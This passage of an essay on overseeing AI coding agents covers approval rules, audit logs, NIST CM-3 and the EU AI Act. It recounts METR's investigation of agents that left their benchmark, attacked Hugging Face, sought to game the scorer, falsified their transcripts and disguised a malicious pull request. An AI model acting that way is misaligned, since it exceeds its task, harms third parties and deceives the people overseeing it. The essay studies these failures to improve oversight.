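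Meta's rule is to judge an automated task by what happened to its earlier changes rather than by the reasons it gives. This is sensible because models' stated reasons often omit what influenced them. Meta reports that changes reviewed by the system had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But the system picks the changes that look safest, so their rates would be lower even if its review found nothing.

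### What the agent must attach, and who may approve

A reviewer with a few minutes can't go looking for evidence, so the agent or the developer has to attach it. The right evidence depends on the change. Here is one way to sort four changes to the billing service:

| Change | Who approves it | What must come with it |
|---|---|---|
| A spelling correction on a help page | An automated reviewer | A passing build |
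| The duplicate check | A person who knows the mailing code | The developer's request and a test run on the final version |
| The new timeout | A person who knows the database | The query's running time in production and a list of the jobs that share the connection |
| A change to the approval rules | The head of engineering | The old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change |

The two edits in the invoice pull request need different evidence and perhaps different reviewers, so the agent should submit them separately. A person can check the evidence for the timeout without relying on the agent's stated reasons.

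The agent that wrote a change should not also approve it. If it misunderstood the code while writing the change, it will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing. If it took a shortcut to pass a test, it would also be judging whether that shortcut was acceptable. Yet in Zhong and colleagues' data, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94% of the 928 conversations that began with an agent commenting on agent-written code.

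Using a different model helps, but the coding agent must also be unable to influence the approval process. Vercel's classifier has no tools and can return only two ratings, so text planted in a pull request could at worst get that pull request approved. The approval rules need protection too. At the software company Ona, according to Stark, the head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or to the reviewing agent's prompt. Ona treats replacing the model as a material change to the policy. It also keeps the agent's review comment with the name of the engineer who merged the change and the time, so an investigator can find the person responsible even when no person reviewed the code.

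### Reconstructing an attack from agents' logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers could learn from the logs. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the third was from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI.

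The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The researchers had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' actions and their full reasoning rather than the summaries that customers usually get. They could trace messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them, so they could check the board and the transcripts against each other.

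METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than for the answers to their tasks. It based this partly on what the agents wrote. A model read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and listed every motive each agent expressed. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully.

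The agents' earlier actions are arguably better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the string that counted as a correct answer. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. For an agent in that position, details of the scorer were more useful than a stolen answer.

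The reasoning is probably also more candid than a commit message would be. The agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Many acknowledged there that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR wrote "seemed" in its conclusion because its evidence had gaps. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, METR took 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This is a good reason to also collect logs that the agent can't reach.

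Investigators with incomplete records can also misread the ones they have. METR's researchers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing, was a phase of one of the agents' projects. On a later visit, with a much fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious pull request a harmless-sounding commit message, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.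 METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. If a company uses one model to write its code, review it and investigate failures, that model's blind spots could affect all three tasks.

The investigation didn't cover how the agents came to behave this way during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The transcripts of the attack can't show this because they begin after the training.

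The billing investigator has a far smaller job but can use parts of METR's method. The first step is to stop any automatic deletion of sessions. The investigator can then compare the agent's log with the database and mail gateway logs, and estimate what is missing before drawing conclusions. Most companies won't have the agent's full reasoning, so they should be less confident about its motives than METR was.

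### What rules require

NIST's catalogue of safeguards, whose control AU-3 lists what an audit record must contain, also has a control for managing changes, CM-3. It requires an organisation to:

- decide which types of change it will control;
- review each proposed change of those types, and approve or reject it with explicit consideration of its effects on security and privacy;
- document the decision;
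- keep records of the changes for a period that the organisation sets;
- have a designated group, such as a change board, oversee the process.

CM-3 matters most for US federal systems where a failure could do serious harm, though companies can adopt it too. It requires teams to document their decision on a change, but not the reason for the change. NIST's accompanying discussion mentions justification as part of change control, but the list of requirements doesn't. A team could therefore comply by recording that a reviewer approved the new timeout after considering its security effects, even if nobody recorded why the timeout was raised.

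CM-3 also doesn't specify that a person must approve each change. Phamous and colleagues similarly argue that compliance frameworks in general require a consistent, auditable process rather than manual review. They add that 52% of approvals under Vercel's old process had no documentation. They are right that a written risk rating gives an auditor more to examine than an undocumented approval. But people still have to decide which changes software may approve and check whether those decisions were sound.

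The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use. People must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article also covers over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

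An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system under the Act. The high-risk uses it lists include recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not writing software. So neither article would require the billing team to keep its agent's sessions, even after 2027.

A company could still come under the Act because of what it does with the agent or its logs. The listed uses include evaluating workers, so an AI system that scored developers from their session logs would probably be high-risk. An agent might also help build a high-risk product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Articles 12 and 14 would then apply to the finished tool rather than to the agent. The Act requires the maker to document the tool's key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". If the agent decided how much a gap in employment should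 count against an applicant, the company would need to document a reason for that choice, which the session log might not contain.

| Rule | Does it apply to the invoice change? | Does it require a record of events? | Does it require a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CM-3 | If the company follows the catalogue | Yes, of changes and decisions | Not for the change itself |
| AI Act, Article 12 | No | Yes, of the AI system's operation | No |
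| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No, it concerns people's ability to oversee | No, but people must be able to interpret the output |
| AI Act, technical documentation | No, only to high-risk products | Not as its main purpose | Yes, for key design choices |

Some open-source projects have begun to write their own rules on AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of these, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure alone would only label the invoice change as AI-assisted, so a reviewer would learn nothing from it about the timeout.

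### Logs that nobody reads

A company can satisfy many of these requirements with logs that nobody opens, then assure auditors and customers that people oversee its agents when those people only click a button. The silent approvals at Vercel and at the company He and colleagues studied suggest this worry is realistic. Google Cloud describes "approval fatigue" on one of its own teams, where developers facing a constant stream of small requests from AI tools began to click "Approve" by reflex. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* warns that reviewers fall back on surface checks, or approve code they don't fully understand, when a thorough review seems to take more effort than it is worth. A stored log may make this worse if reviewers approve more readily because someone could always check later.

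The Hugging Face case suggests that an unread log can still deter some misconduct, but also that an agent expecting someone to read its log may put its effort into misleading the reader. Agents held back from submitting the answers they had worked out because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. METR believes OpenAI had never set up that check, so the expectation alone prevented the simplest form of cheating. But the agents didn't return to honest work. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the attack grew out of the wider effort to fool the scorer.

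Sampling is a better reason to keep logs. Suppose a team picks 60 automatically approved changes at random each month and has someone study each one with its log. If 5% of all these changes have a serious problem that a careful reader would recognise, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 45%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a team's approval rules are too loose, but it will usually miss a rare disaster. The team has to keep every change's log because it draws the sample after the changes have merged.

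Software can also check every log, including those no person will open. A simple program could flag any change whose last edit came after its last test, or any edit to a file the developer had asked the agent to leave alone. Companies already use software to enforce rules on the code itself. Cloudflare's AI reviewer withholds approval or blocks a merge when a change breaks a mandatory engineering rule. Such checks find only problems that someone thought to specify. They could flag the invoice timeout as untested, but probably wouldn't identify it as a workaround for a slow test database.

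These replies justify storing logs, but not calling a stored log human oversight. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and monitor which code people no longer review. A company could also record what each approver opened before approving. An entry such as "approved by a person who opened the diff but not the session log" would show an investigator or auditor how much oversight the invoice change had received.
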